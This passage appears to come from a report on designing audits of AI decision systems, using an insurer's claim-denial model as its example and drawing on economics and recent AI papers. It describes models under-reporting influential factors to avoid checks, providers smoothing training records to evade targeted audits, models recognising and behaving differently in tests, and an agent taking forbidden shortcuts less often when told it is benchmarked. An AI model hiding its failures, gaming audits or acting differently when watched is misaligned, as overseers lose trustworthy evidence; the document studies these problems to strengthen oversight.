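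Neyman's formula may not be the right way to divide the 450 targeted reviews either. It sends most of them to routine denials because there are so many. Moving 50 reviews from routine to unusual denials would raise the chance of finding an unusual error from 88% to 99%, and would find slightly more wrongful denials in total. An auditor wouldn't know these error rates in the first year, but could use that year's results to adjust the next year's plan.

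### What happens when the targets are wrong

The calculations so far assume that the auditor is right about where to look. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured how much targeting helps when the auditor is right and how much it hurts when the auditor is wrong. They studied an arrangement in which a client pays an outside provider to fine-tune a language model, or train an existing model further on new data. The provider might skip some training steps or change the agreed settings. An auditor can rerun chosen steps and compare the results with the provider's records.

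Xia and colleagues' system ranks the steps by how unusual the provider's reported figures look. It uses about 80% of the checks on the most suspicious 15% of steps, and draws the rest at random from all the steps it hasn't picked. They planted bad steps in training runs of 100 steps. In some runs they quadrupled the learning rate, which controls how much a step changes the model, and in others they skipped the update. They calculated how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of picking a bad step.

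| Planted deviation | Bad steps among the most suspicious 15% | Checks needed, uniform sampling | Checks needed, targeted sampling | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled in 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled in 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Update skipped in 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

In the last row, the targeted plan uses 15 checks on suspicious steps that are all honest. The remaining 31 checks cover the other 85 steps about as thoroughly as 37 checks cover all 100. Audit time isn't proportional to the number of checks, because rerunning one step can require rerunning several before it.

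The nine extra checks are fewer than the 25 or 14 saved, but an auditor with a fixed budget can't add them, so a bad ranking reduces the auditor's chance of finding anything. Xia and colleagues also trained a larger model for 200 steps, five of them bad. Ten uniformly sampled checks had a 23% chance of including at least one bad step. Ten targeted checks had a 64% chance when the bad steps used an altered learning rate, but when they skipped updates, the chance was 5% in two runs and 30% in a third.

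Xia and colleagues knew where the bad steps were when they set these budgets, but a real auditor would not. They also took the audit times from a single honest training run of a small model. The danger they found also applies to insurance claims, because a reviewer looking in the wrong place will miss errors elsewhere.

### The size of the random floor

A random floor limits the damage if the auditor guesses wrong about where failures occur. Suppose the insurer has begun to approve cheaper treatments than some patients need, affecting 1% of approvals, or 700 patients a year. The auditor has directed all its targeted reviews at denials, so the problem can only be found through the random reviews. The next table compares floors of different sizes, with the remaining reviews divided among denials as before.

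| Random floor | Approvals reviewed | Chance of finding the problem in approvals | Chance of finding a wrongful denial of an unusual claim | Wrongful denials found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% | 14.6 |
| 50 | 35 | 30% | 88% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 70 | 51% | 86% | 12.5 |
| 150 | 105 | 65% | 83% | 11.5 |
| 500 | 350 | 97% | 40% | 4.1 |

For every 50 reviews added to the floor, the auditor finds about one fewer wrongful denial. The first 50 add 30 percentage points to the chance of finding the unexpected problem, the next 50 add 21, and the 50 after that add 15. The benefit also depends on the reviewers asking whether the patient got the right treatment, not just whether the rules allowed the approval.

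The right size for the floor depends on the fine. With an $8 million fine, deterrence requires a 20% chance of exposing the problem in approvals. A floor of 50 inspections gives more than that, so a tenth of the budget is enough. With a $2 million fine, the required chance rises to 50%, and the floor has to be about 100 inspections, or a fifth of the budget. A fifth is also safer in the first year or two, before the auditor has tested its idea of where the errors are.

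The auditor should set the minimum for random draws as a number of cases. Xia and colleagues reserve a percentage, and their rounding rule leaves no random draws when there are four checks or fewer. Fixing the number in the audit contract also makes it harder to divert those cases to more promising leads.

### Whether to publish the targets

Deterrence depends on the developer knowing that an inspection is likely. In the models of Carroll and Egorov and of Brzustowski and Erlanson, everyone knows the inspection probabilities before reporting. But the people in those models can only lie about the facts, whereas a developer can retrain its AI system so that the errors fall where inspectors don't look.

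*ReplayAudit* gives some evidence of this risk. In the 200-step runs, Xia and colleagues replaced the provider's figures for the bad steps with smoother ones, as a provider who knew the ranking rule might do. None of the bad steps then ranked among the most suspicious, and the targeted plan needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for uniform sampling. This was a calculation on stored records, and no provider was trying to evade an audit. Their protocol still fixes the ranking rule and the number of checks before training begins, but it draws the steps only after the provider has sealed its records.

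An AI auditor can publish its broad targets and withhold the detailed ones until the year's decisions are final. It should publish the size of the random floor, the penalties and a minimum number of reviews for each category, so that the insurer knows no category is exempt. Hiding the focus on denials would achieve little, because the insurer knows which errors save it money and sees which files the auditor requests. The auditor should not reveal the finer signals it uses within a category, such as particular diagnoses or claim amounts, until the insurer has handed over a log of those decisions and can no longer change it.

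## Letting the developer's own report direct the inspection

An auditor who can do only 500 reviews might ask the developer where its model fails and focus most of the reviews there. The developer knows the model best, so its answer could be a better guide than the auditor's guesses. But a developer that expects inspectors to look where it admits failures has a reason to admit fewer. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with language models as the reporters.

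### Why following admissions rewards silence

In one set-up, a language model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each factor in the question influenced its answer. To check a rating, the auditor replaces that factor several times and counts how often the answer changes. For example, in a question about two job candidates, the auditor might swap their races. Each test takes another call to the model, so the auditor can check only some of the factors.

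For each factor the auditor checks, the model loses points equal to the squared difference between its rating and the measured influence. If *v* is the rating, *d* the true influence and *n* the number of tests, the average loss on a checked factor is

(*v* − *d*)² + *d*(1 − *d*)/*n*

An honest rating makes the first term zero. The second term comes from luck, since a factor that changes the answer half the time will rarely do so in exactly half of the tests. The model can't reduce that term by changing its rating, so an honest rating is best as long as the chance of a check is fixed.

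Under the *proportional rule*, the auditor checks each factor with a probability proportional to its rating. An honest model loses points by chance on the factors it names, while a model that rates everything at zero is never checked and loses none. By Proposition 2, honesty is therefore not the only best reply when at least two factors change the answer some of the time but not always.

Rewarding disclosure creates the opposite problem. If the auditor adds a bonus of *B* points for each named factor it checks, the model can name a factor that had no influence and gain *B* − *v*² whenever the auditor checks it. Proposition 3 shows that inventing such a factor scores better than staying silent for some ratings *v* between zero and √*B*.

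The remedy is to make some checks independent of the ratings. If every factor has a fixed, positive chance of a check, honesty is the developer's only best reply (Theorem 4). In Theorem 5, the auditor spends a share of its budget (the floor) regardless of the ratings and the rest in proportion to them. If the floor is large enough, the developer does better by being honest than by staying completely silent.

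Suppose two factors each change the answer half the time, and the auditor can afford to check one factor with three tests.

| Audit rule | Average loss if honest | Average loss if silent |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.083 | 0 |
| Mixed, 10% floor | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| Mixed, 30% floor | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| Fixed chance for each factor | 0.083 | 0.333 |

The floor has to exceed 25% in this example. If each factor changed the answer only one time in 20, the floor would have to exceed 86%, because luck would make up most of the loss. A factor that always changes the answer involves no luck, so staying silent about it does only as well as honesty, and even a tiny floor is enough. The mixed rule leaves a small incentive to understate the factors whose measurements depend most on luck. Theorem 5 doesn't rule this out because it compares honesty only with complete silence.

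Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. They used 200 problems from each of four benchmarks covering social bias, arithmetic, reading across several paragraphs, and yes/no questions that need several facts. They first simulated a reporter that always chose the ratings with the highest expected score, given the influences they had measured.

| Audit rule | Factors rated truthfully | Factors wrongly rated zero | Factors overrated |
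|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| Proportional with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Fixed chance for each factor | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 63.1% in the first row were probably the factors with no influence, whose true rating is zero. If so, the simulated reporter hid every factor that mattered. With a 10% floor, it rated about 98% of factors truthfully, and two other scoring rules gave the same result. This small floor probably worked because most of the influential factors changed the answer every time, so 10% may not be enough for an auditor who measures rare errors.

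The evidence from real models is weaker. When Zhang and colleagues listed several possible reports with the expected reward beside each, the models nearly always chose silence under the proportional rule and honesty under the fixed one. This shows little more than an ability to pick the largest number. Without the rewards listed, the models chose the honest report much less often. Over repeated rounds with a running score, they hid more factors under the proportional rule than under the fixed one.

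In one example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given a description of an engineering interview in which Helen did badly on the maths questions and John did well. Its output was that John was good at maths. The reported influence of gender was zero, yet changing the candidates' gender changed the output. Because of that zero, an auditor following the proportional rule would never have tested gender.

The reporter in these experiments is a model, not a company, and it may be unable to identify what influenced its answer. Another model named one of ten paragraphs as important, although changing any of the ten changed its answer. A company can also be unaware of its failures, especially if it never looks for them, but it has lawyers, has money at stake, and can work out for itself that it benefits from staying silent.

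Suppose the insurer admits 300 wrongful denials of routine claims, 20 of complex claims and none of unusual claims. If the auditor divided its 450 targeted reviews in the same proportions, it would read about 422 routine denials, 28 complex ones and no unusual ones. The random floor of 50 reviews would include only one unusual denial on average, with a 5% chance of exposing an error in that category. The auditor should therefore reserve some targeted reviews for each category. With an $8 million fine, reviewing five unusual denials would be enough to deter the insurer from falsely reporting no errors among them.

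### Inspecting the claim that pays

Townsend's lender also uses the report to decide whom to audit, but his contracts keep borrowers honest because the lender audits the claim that would save the borrower money. The proportional rule has the auditor check the factors that the model discloses, but not its denials. A model that discloses a factor also ends up worse off than one that doesn't, whereas Townsend's honest bankrupt borrower pays less than the full debt, even after the cost of the audit.

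A regulator can use reports safely if it inspects the statements that would benefit the developer if believed, and doesn't let an admission raise the developer's expected penalty. For the insurer, such a statement would be that it has wrongly denied few or no claims in some category. This rule is an inference from the two models, but the part about admissions follows from simple arithmetic.

Suppose again that the insurer gains $2 million from its wrongful denials, and that it loses that gain and pays an $8 million fine if an inspection exposes them. If the chance of exposure is 21%, keeping quiet costs the insurer $2.1 million on average, slightly more than the $2 million it would repay if it admitted the errors. But if admitting them prompts extra inspections that lead to another $1 million in fines on average, admission costs $3 million. The insurer will then keep quiet unless the chance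 of exposure is at least 30%.

The regulator may still have to read some of the admitted cases to find out whom the insurer should compensate, or whether its repair worked. It can do that without discouraging admissions if further errors of the same kind lead to repayment but no fine.

Fear of penalties can also stop a company from investigating its own failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that firms worried about liability bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and cites evidence of this from cyber insurance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests combining incident reporting with safe harbours, which limit the penalties for those who report.

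### What an admission should cost

The penalty for an admitted violation has to be low enough to encourage honesty but high enough to discourage violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, found a penalty that does both. In their basic model, an authority examines people with probability *p* and imposes a sanction *s* on those who have committed a harmful act. It can instead let violators admit the act and pay *ps*, and examine only the people who admit nothing. Violators expect to pay the same amount either way, so the change doesn't encourage more violations, and the authority saves the cost of examining those who confess.

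The regulator with 100 insurers, 30 of which have something to hide, makes 21 inspections a year if it inspects 21% of them. If those 30 admit their violations, it needs to inspect only 21% of the other 70, or about 15, which saves about $6 million at $1 million per inspection. But it must also pay to process every admission, including those from insurers it would never have inspected. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, the scheme is still worthwhile here if processing an admission costs less than about $270,000.

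The price *ps* can be too low to compensate the victims. If the chance of inspection were 10%, the insurer would admit its violations only if admitting them cost it $1 million or less, half of what it gained from its patients. In that case, I would raise the inspection probability before letting the insurer keep the other $1 million.

Some people might admit a small violation to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell therefore let the chance of an examination depend on what a person admits. If *r* is the payment for the admitted violation, *R* the payment for admitting the worst one and *S* the largest possible sanction, the minimum chance is

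(*R* − *r*) / (*S* − *r*)

This has the same form as the minimum audit probability in the loan example. The next table applies it to an insurer that pays $2 million for the fullest admission and $10 million if an inspection exposes a lie.

| What the insurer admits | Payment on admission | Minimum chance of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 20% |
| Half of its gain | $1 million | 11% |
| Three-quarters of its gain | $1.5 million | 6% |
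| All of its gain | $2 million | 0% |

The last insurer needs no inspection only because it has nothing worse to hide. A real insurer can admit every wrongful denial of routine claims and hide its wrongful denials of unusual ones, so an admission should reduce inspections only in the category it covers.

The discount should also depend on when the admission comes. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the less evidence the police have when someone confesses, the larger the reduction should be. An insurer that admits an error only after the auditor has asked for the file has saved the auditor little work. Even a well-chosen discount won't persuade everyone, since some violators underestimate the chance of an inspection and others don't know they have broken a rule. But Kaplow and Shavell thought the usual discounts were too small, often modest even where violators had a good chance of escaping punishment.

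### An audit on request

A developer may also have a good reason to ask for an inspection. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Marina Halac and Pierre Yared consider cases such as a manager who knows what budget a project needs but wants a larger one. They show that if audits are worth using and cost less than a certain amount, the best rule is a *threshold with an escape clause*. The manager can choose any budget up to a limit. If he needs much more, he can request an audit, and headquarters then gives him what the evidence justifies. Auditing everyone is never the best rule, however little an audit costs.

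A similar arrangement could follow the insurer's disclosure of wrongful denials, which obliges it to reopen the claims and pay them. The insurer knows how long the work will take but would like longer, since it keeps the money in the meantime. The regulator could let it choose any deadline up to 60 days and offer an audit only if it says it needs more than 80, so the disclosure itself wouldn't trigger an audit. An insurer that needs 70 days would have to manage in 60, because the extra ten days aren't worth the cost of an audit. If an insurer requested an audit and turned out to need less than 80 days, the regulator would punish it with a shorter deadline.

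At somewhat higher audit costs, the regulator may do better auditing only the middling requests and letting the longest through unchecked. But it would then have to grant some insurers more time than an audit showed they needed, since they would otherwise ask for the longest deadline to avoid the audit. If the regulator can't keep a promise to grant that extra time, the escape clause is again the best rule whenever audits are worth using. The regulator also couldn't punish an insurer that needed only 70 days, so the insurer's own cost of going through an audit would have to discourage small requests. Halac and Yared still assume that the regulator performs every audit it has agreed to and that the audit reveals the truth.

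### How few scores need a check

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) calculate how many reports an examiner has to verify. In their example, students report their own scores on a home exam, and the examiner can retest some of them in class. Honesty must be each student's best choice whatever the others do, and an honest student must never get less than his true score. The examiner wants to retest few students and inflate grades as little as possible.

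The best scheme has a cut-off *c*. Students who report a score of *c* or less receive *c* without a check. The examiner checks a higher score *t* with probability

(*t* − *c*) / (*t* + *x*)

where *x* is how far below zero a liar's grade can fall. An honest student receives *t*, and any lie above the cut-off is worth exactly *c* on average, so nobody gains by lying. Meir and colleagues prove that no other scheme that meets their conditions can inflate grades less without checking more students. From the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, they calculate that checking 20% of students would keep average inflation below 5% of the grade, even if a caught liar only received a zero.

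Suppose each insurer reports a reliability score from 0 to 100 for its denials, and the regulator charges a lower supervision fee for a higher score. With a cut-off of 60, the chances of a check are as follows.

| Reported score | Chance of a check if a liar gets a score of 0 | Chance if a liar gets a score of −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or less | 0% | 0% |
| 70 | 14% | 6% |
| 80 | 25% | 11% |
| 90 | 33% | 16% |
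| 100 | 40% | 20% |

The regulator inspects insurers that report a perfect record the most, and does not inspect those that disclose many wrongful denials and so report a low score. This saves inspections but gives some insurers more credit than they deserve. For example, an insurer with a true score of 40 receives the fee reduction for a score of 60. A lower cut-off would reduce this excess credit but require more inspections.

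These figures depend on a check that reveals the true score. A sample of 42 unusual denials gives only a rough estimate of an insurer's reliability, so a regulator that punished every mismatch would punish honest insurers too. Meir and colleagues' simplest scheme for such noisy checks verifies a reported score of 80 with 80% probability and inflates some grades by up to 25 points. It must also be able to lower a grade to −75. If grades cannot go below zero, Meir and colleagues suspect that no scheme does better than checking some people at random and giving everyone else full marks.

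## When an inspection gives a wrong answer

An expert who rereads a denied claim may overlook the line in the medical record that shows the patient was covered, or may misread the rules and call a correct denial wrong. Townsend's model assumes that neither mistake happens, but both occur in real audits, and each weakens the incentive to be honest.

### What wrong verdicts do to deterrence

Let *d* be the probability that an inspection catches a real failure, and *a* the probability that it flags something sound. Suppose the inspection checks a developer's whole report, and the developer keeps its gain *g* even if the inspection exposes the lie. A false report is then worth *g* − *pdF* on average. An honest report is no longer worth zero, because an honest developer sometimes pays the fine too, and loses *paF* on average. Honesty is at least as good when

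*p*(*d* − *a*)*F* ≥ *g*

For the insurer with a $2 million gain and an $8 million fine, the minimum inspection probability was 25% with perfect inspections.

| Chance of exposing a false report (*d*) | Chance of condemning an honest one (*a*) | Minimum inspection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 80% | 0% | 31% |
| 80% | 10% | 36% |
| 80% | 30% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | No probability is high enough |

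Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, give the same condition for any offence and credit Png (1986) with the point that both errors weaken deterrence. Missed violations lower the expected fine for breaking a rule and wrongful convictions raise the expected fine for obeying it, so both reduce the incentive to obey. Under the standard theory, the two errors are therefore equally harmful to deterrence, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) note.

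They are not equally harmful in other respects. With a 36% chance of inspection and a 10% false alarm rate, the regulator fines about 3.6 of every 100 honest insurers each year. Polinsky and Shavell point out that wrongful convictions discourage people from taking part in a useful activity and may lead them to take excessive precautions. An insurer, for example, might approve claims it should refuse.

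*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a firm, such as a lender, that scores applicants and audits the claims they could fake. When audits sometimes accuse honest applicants, welfare is highest if the firm audits just enough to deter faking, and any further auditing does net harm. Any extra auditing that an AI auditor does as a margin above this minimum therefore causes harm that it would not cause if inspections were perfect.

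They also find that a firm that bears none of the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more detection. This weakens the old argument for high fines and rare inspections. A $40 million fine would let the regulator inspect only 7% of insurers, but an honest insurer would have to pay it if a reviewer wrongly faulted it.

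When an inspection misses a failure, the result looks the same as it would for an honest report. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019), a check sometimes fails and repeats what the person claimed, so a result that matches the claim is weak evidence that the claim is true. The best rule may then treat all sufficiently extreme claims alike. This suggests that an AI regulator should give a claimed error rate of 0.1% no more credit than one of 1% if its reviewers can't tell the two apart.

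### More reviews can make a verdict worse

The same two probabilities apply to a reviewer who rereads a single decision, but false alarms accumulate as more decisions are reviewed. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong denials and flag 3% of correct ones. The insurer reports no wrongful denials of unusual claims, and the auditor rejects the report after a single flag. The table compares an insurer whose model makes no such errors with one whose model gets 5% wrong.

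| Denials reviewed | Chance of rejecting the false report | Chance of rejecting the true report | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.7% | 14.1% | 17.6 |
| 20 | 78.3% | 45.6% | 32.7 |
| 59 | 98.9% | 83.4% | 15.5 |

Deterrence depends on the last column. It peaks at about 20 reviews and then falls, because the auditor condemns nearly everyone by 59 reviews. Five reviews were enough with perfect reviewers, when the fine was $8 million and the insurer had to repay its gain. With imperfect reviewers, both 5 and 59 reviews fall just short of the 20 points needed.

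A second reading of each flagged case fixes most of this. If a flag counts only when another expert agrees, and the two experts make mistakes independently, 59 reviews reject the false report 92% of the time and the true one 5% of the time. This adds little work, since on average only two to four of the 59 cases need a second reading.

Independence between the two readers is hard to achieve, though. When Medicare's rules left it unclear whether an insurer could demand an X-ray before a CT scan, a second physician could not have settled the question any better than the first. If half of the false flags come from unclear rules that mislead both readers, the auditor still rejects the true report about 60% of the time. The auditor should get such rules clarified before counting these cases as errors.

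### Correcting a measured error rate

False alarms also distort the measured error rate. If the true rate is *e*, reviewers flag a share *ed* + (1 − *e*)*a* of the cases they read. Solving for *e* gives

*e* = (observed rate − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

Suppose reviewers flag 5% of cases, and they catch 90% of real failures (*d*) but also flag 3% of cases with no failure (*a*). The true failure rate is then about 0.02/0.87, or 2.3%, and more than half of the flags are false alarms. That share rises as failures become rarer, so an auditor who publishes raw counts will overstate the failure rate most in the categories where the model rarely fails.

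The correction makes the estimate less certain. With 500 reviews, the observed 5% has a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. Dividing by 0.87 widens the margin to 2.2 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 4.5%. The corrected estimate also depends heavily on *a*. If the false alarm rate is really 2%, the estimate is 3.4%, and if it is 4%, the estimate is 1.2%. An error in *d* matters much less. If *d* is 80% instead of 90%, the estimate rises only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

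More reviews don't remove an error in *a*. The auditor can estimate *a* by slipping cases that a panel has already settled into the reviews, but estimating a 3% rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,100 correct denials, more than twice its annual review budget. It can build this set over several years or share one with other regulators. Until then, it should report the corrected rate for a range of plausible values of *a*.

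### When the audited system is not the deployed one

Even a perfect reviewer gets the wrong answer if the decisions under review don't represent what the system does in use. Suppose a model gets 5% of real claims wrong but only 3% of the auditor's test claims. The auditor will measure 3%, and a larger sample of test claims will make the auditor more confident in the wrong number.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for online platforms in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*. A regulator can get data through an official interface, which is convenient but identifies the regulator to the platform. It can also collect what ordinary users see, which is slower and may lack the facts the audit needs. The paper proposes doing both and comparing the results.

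The comparison works only if the auditor knows how the two sources should relate, a link called a proxy in the paper. If both should contain the same data, any mismatch is evidence of manipulation. An auditor that has no idea how they relate can't detect manipulation at all. The paper's main theorem implies that an auditor able to verify every answer from the official interface could do the audit with the independent data alone, given enough queries. In practical cases, which lie between these extremes, the auditor has to split a fixed number of queries between measuring the property and checking the source.

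Every insurance denial produces a letter, so an auditor can collect letters from hospitals and patients and look for each one in the insurer's log. If the log misstated or left out 5% of denials, a random sample of 59 letters would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those denials. Clerks can do this matching, so it needn't use any of the 500 expert reviews.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) leaves manipulation-proof auditing for future work. Such auditing includes closing loopholes that let a company pass without meeting a rule's aim, and guaranteeing that the evidence reflects the deployed system. Sealing the records before the auditor draws the sample, as in *ReplayAudit*, addresses part of this problem.

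### Models that recognise a test

With language models, the difference can arise without any decision by the developer. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 50%. The scores ran from 76% to 89%, and within each company's closed models the newest did best. The paper treats this as an upper bound, since a model that can tell when asked may not consider the question otherwise. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from any one company's traffic. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American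 models within months.

It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of the others, but the paper finds no systematic effect of awareness on outcomes. A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a larger change. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), by contrast,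 cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, and naming the wrong purpose made them worse. So an auditor can't assume that models do better in tests than in real use, and no standard correction will turn a test result into a deployed failure rate.

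An auditor also cannot conclude that a model is unaware of a test because its response doesn't mention one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activations of six open models distinguished tests from ordinary prompts better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts gave no sign that the model recognized a test. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

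This evidence concerns language models, mostly in conversations or long tasks, and a simple claims-scoring model may have no comparable ability. For either kind of model, the safest course is to review decisions it has already made for real users. An auditor that must use invented cases should follow Li and colleagues' advice and report how recognisable the cases are alongside the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates a simple check, in which the developer compares how often its model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in ordinary traffic. A much higher rate in the tests is a warning, though the report cautions that a low rate proves nothing.

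### What each level of access adds

An auditor's access determines which of these mistakes the auditor can catch. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the following levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor can examine | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Answers to inputs the auditor chooses | Direct evidence about this model, including in situations that haven't yet arisen | Causes, and failures that no query happens to trigger |
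| Partial internal access ("grey-box") | For example, the probabilities the model gives to possible answers | More efficient searches for failures | Depends on what the developer provides |
| Full internal access ("white-box") | Weights and activations, with the ability to retrain the model | Stronger searches for rare failures, and some evidence about causes | How the developer built the system and uses it |
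| Documentation ("outside-the-box") | Code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own tests | Better-aimed tests, and the decisions behind a failure | How the finished model behaves |

Cen and Alur give an example of what documentation can reveal. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which spread more emotional content. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the formula earlier could have asked the company to justify it. But documents can't replace access to the model, because the same data and training procedure can produce many models that behave differently.

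Both papers accept that queries alone are sometimes not enough, but they disagree about how far to trust them. Cen and Alur make queries the minimum for any audit because they are cheap, work on any type of model and expose few trade secrets. They would add further access only where the legal question requires it, and they write that query results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues argue that the choice of queries biases the results, and that a developer who knows the tests can improve the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They want internal access and documentation whenever an audit needs to be rigorous.

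Casper and colleagues have the better case on faithfulness. The guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the deployed system and the system treats those queries like any others, and Cen and Alur list ensuring this as an open problem. But internal access doesn't yet fully solve the problem. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report based partly on 25 expert interviews, concludes that models adjusting to tests already threaten the validity of some audits, and that methods for reading a model's internals are promising but too immature to compensate.

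The access an auditor needs also depends on what it is trying to find out. To measure how often the insurer wrongly denies claims, the auditor needs the decision log, the medical records and enough deployment detail to confirm which version of the model made each decision. The model's weights would add little to that measurement, but they would be more useful if the auditor were looking for a rare failure that no past claim had triggered.

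### When to pay for a better inspection

A regulator with a fixed sum can buy more inspections or better ones. If each inspection costs *c*, the deterrence it gets per dollar is proportional to

(*d* − *a*) / *c*

A more reliable inspection is therefore worth buying when it raises *d* − *a* by a larger percentage than it raises the cost. Suppose a second expert raises *d* from 80% to 90% and cuts *a* from 10% to 5%. *d* − *a* then rises 21%, from 70 points to 85, so if the original inspection costs $1 million, the more reliable one is worth up to $1.21 million. It is worth somewhat more if the regulator also cares about honest insurers' losses from wrongful fines, which fall from an average of $286,000 a year to $118,000.

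Reliability matters more when the auditor wants to measure a rate. The variance of the corrected estimate falls with the square of *d* − *a*, so the same improvement makes each review worth at least 47% more. The gain is smaller for an auditor who only wants to find individual errors and get them corrected. That depends mainly on *d*, and raising *d* from 80% to 90% finds one-eighth more errors per case.

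Sometimes extra inspections can't help. A regulator that already inspects every report can strengthen deterrence only through better inspections or larger fines. An auditor that rejects a report after one unconfirmed flag makes matters worse with every case it inspects beyond the twentieth, so it should spend any additional money on second readings. If the auditor hasn't yet confirmed that the log matches the letters patients received, it should do that first.

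## When the model's behaviour cannot be described in advance

The auditor has so far relied on a list of possible failures to choose targets, test the insurer's claims and divide its 500 reviews. Such a list can cover most of what matters in a model that only approves or denies claims. It will cover much less if the insurer switches to a language model that also summarises medical records, writes to patients and negotiates with hospitals.

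The regulator can't write the audit rule without a list of possible failures. Townsend's contract specifies which earnings lead to an audit, but a regulator can't specify failures that nobody has thought of. The honesty constraint also fails, because a developer can't truthfully report what it doesn't know, and it may prefer not to find out.

### Agreements with gaps

An *incomplete contract* is an agreement that does not state the consequences of some events. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons economists have given for such gaps. The parties may not think of an event, may decide it is not worth writing a clause about, or may know that no court could verify it. A party may also deliberately avoid mentioning an event. A developer that knows of a strange failure does not want the regulations to cover it, and asking for a clause about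 it would reveal the failure.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, ask who decides what a contract leaves open. They distinguish specific rights, which the contract spells out, from *residual rights*, which cover everything else and belong to the owner of the asset. If a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants more, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print them. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrow the owner's residual right to the power to keep other people away from the asset.

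An AI developer owns the model, the logs and the test results. If a regulation entitles the auditor only to certain named documents, the developer can refuse to hand over anything else, including a record that would reveal an unexpected failure. Grossman and Hart assume that a change of owner doesn't affect what anyone can audit, but they say in a note that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, in which case the owner of the records controls who can learn from them.

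Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an incomplete contract to an AI system's reward function, the score that the system learns to maximize. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't depend on vases. A human worker with an equally incomplete contract walks around the vase, since she knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult the outside rules and customs that fill the gaps in human contracts. A regulator's task is easier in this respect, because the people who run the developer can already consult those rules and customs.

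### Failures that no rule captures

Some failures are hard to describe, even for people who recognise them at once. Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003), in *Undescribable Events*, give the example of academic tenure. A department could promise tenure to anyone with a certain number of papers in top journals, but that would reward some weak candidates and lose some strong ones. American research departments instead judge each case when it comes up, despite the cost and the disputes.

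In their model, an endless list of yes-or-no features describes each possible situation, and a contract can refer to only a finite number of them. The parties know how likely an event *Z* is and can tell afterwards whether it has happened. In the extreme case, however,

Pr(*Z* given *A*) = Pr(*Z*)

for every set of situations *A* that a finite contract can describe. Two people who would like to insure each other against *Z* then do best with no contract at all, because no clause they could write would pay out more often when *Z* happens than when it doesn't.

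Suppose 2% of an insurer's denials were wrong in this way. The rate would be 2% among denials above $5,000, among denials to diabetics over 70, and in any other category anyone could write down. Targeting would be useless, so the auditor should draw cases at random. The experts could still recognise each wrongful denial when they read the file.

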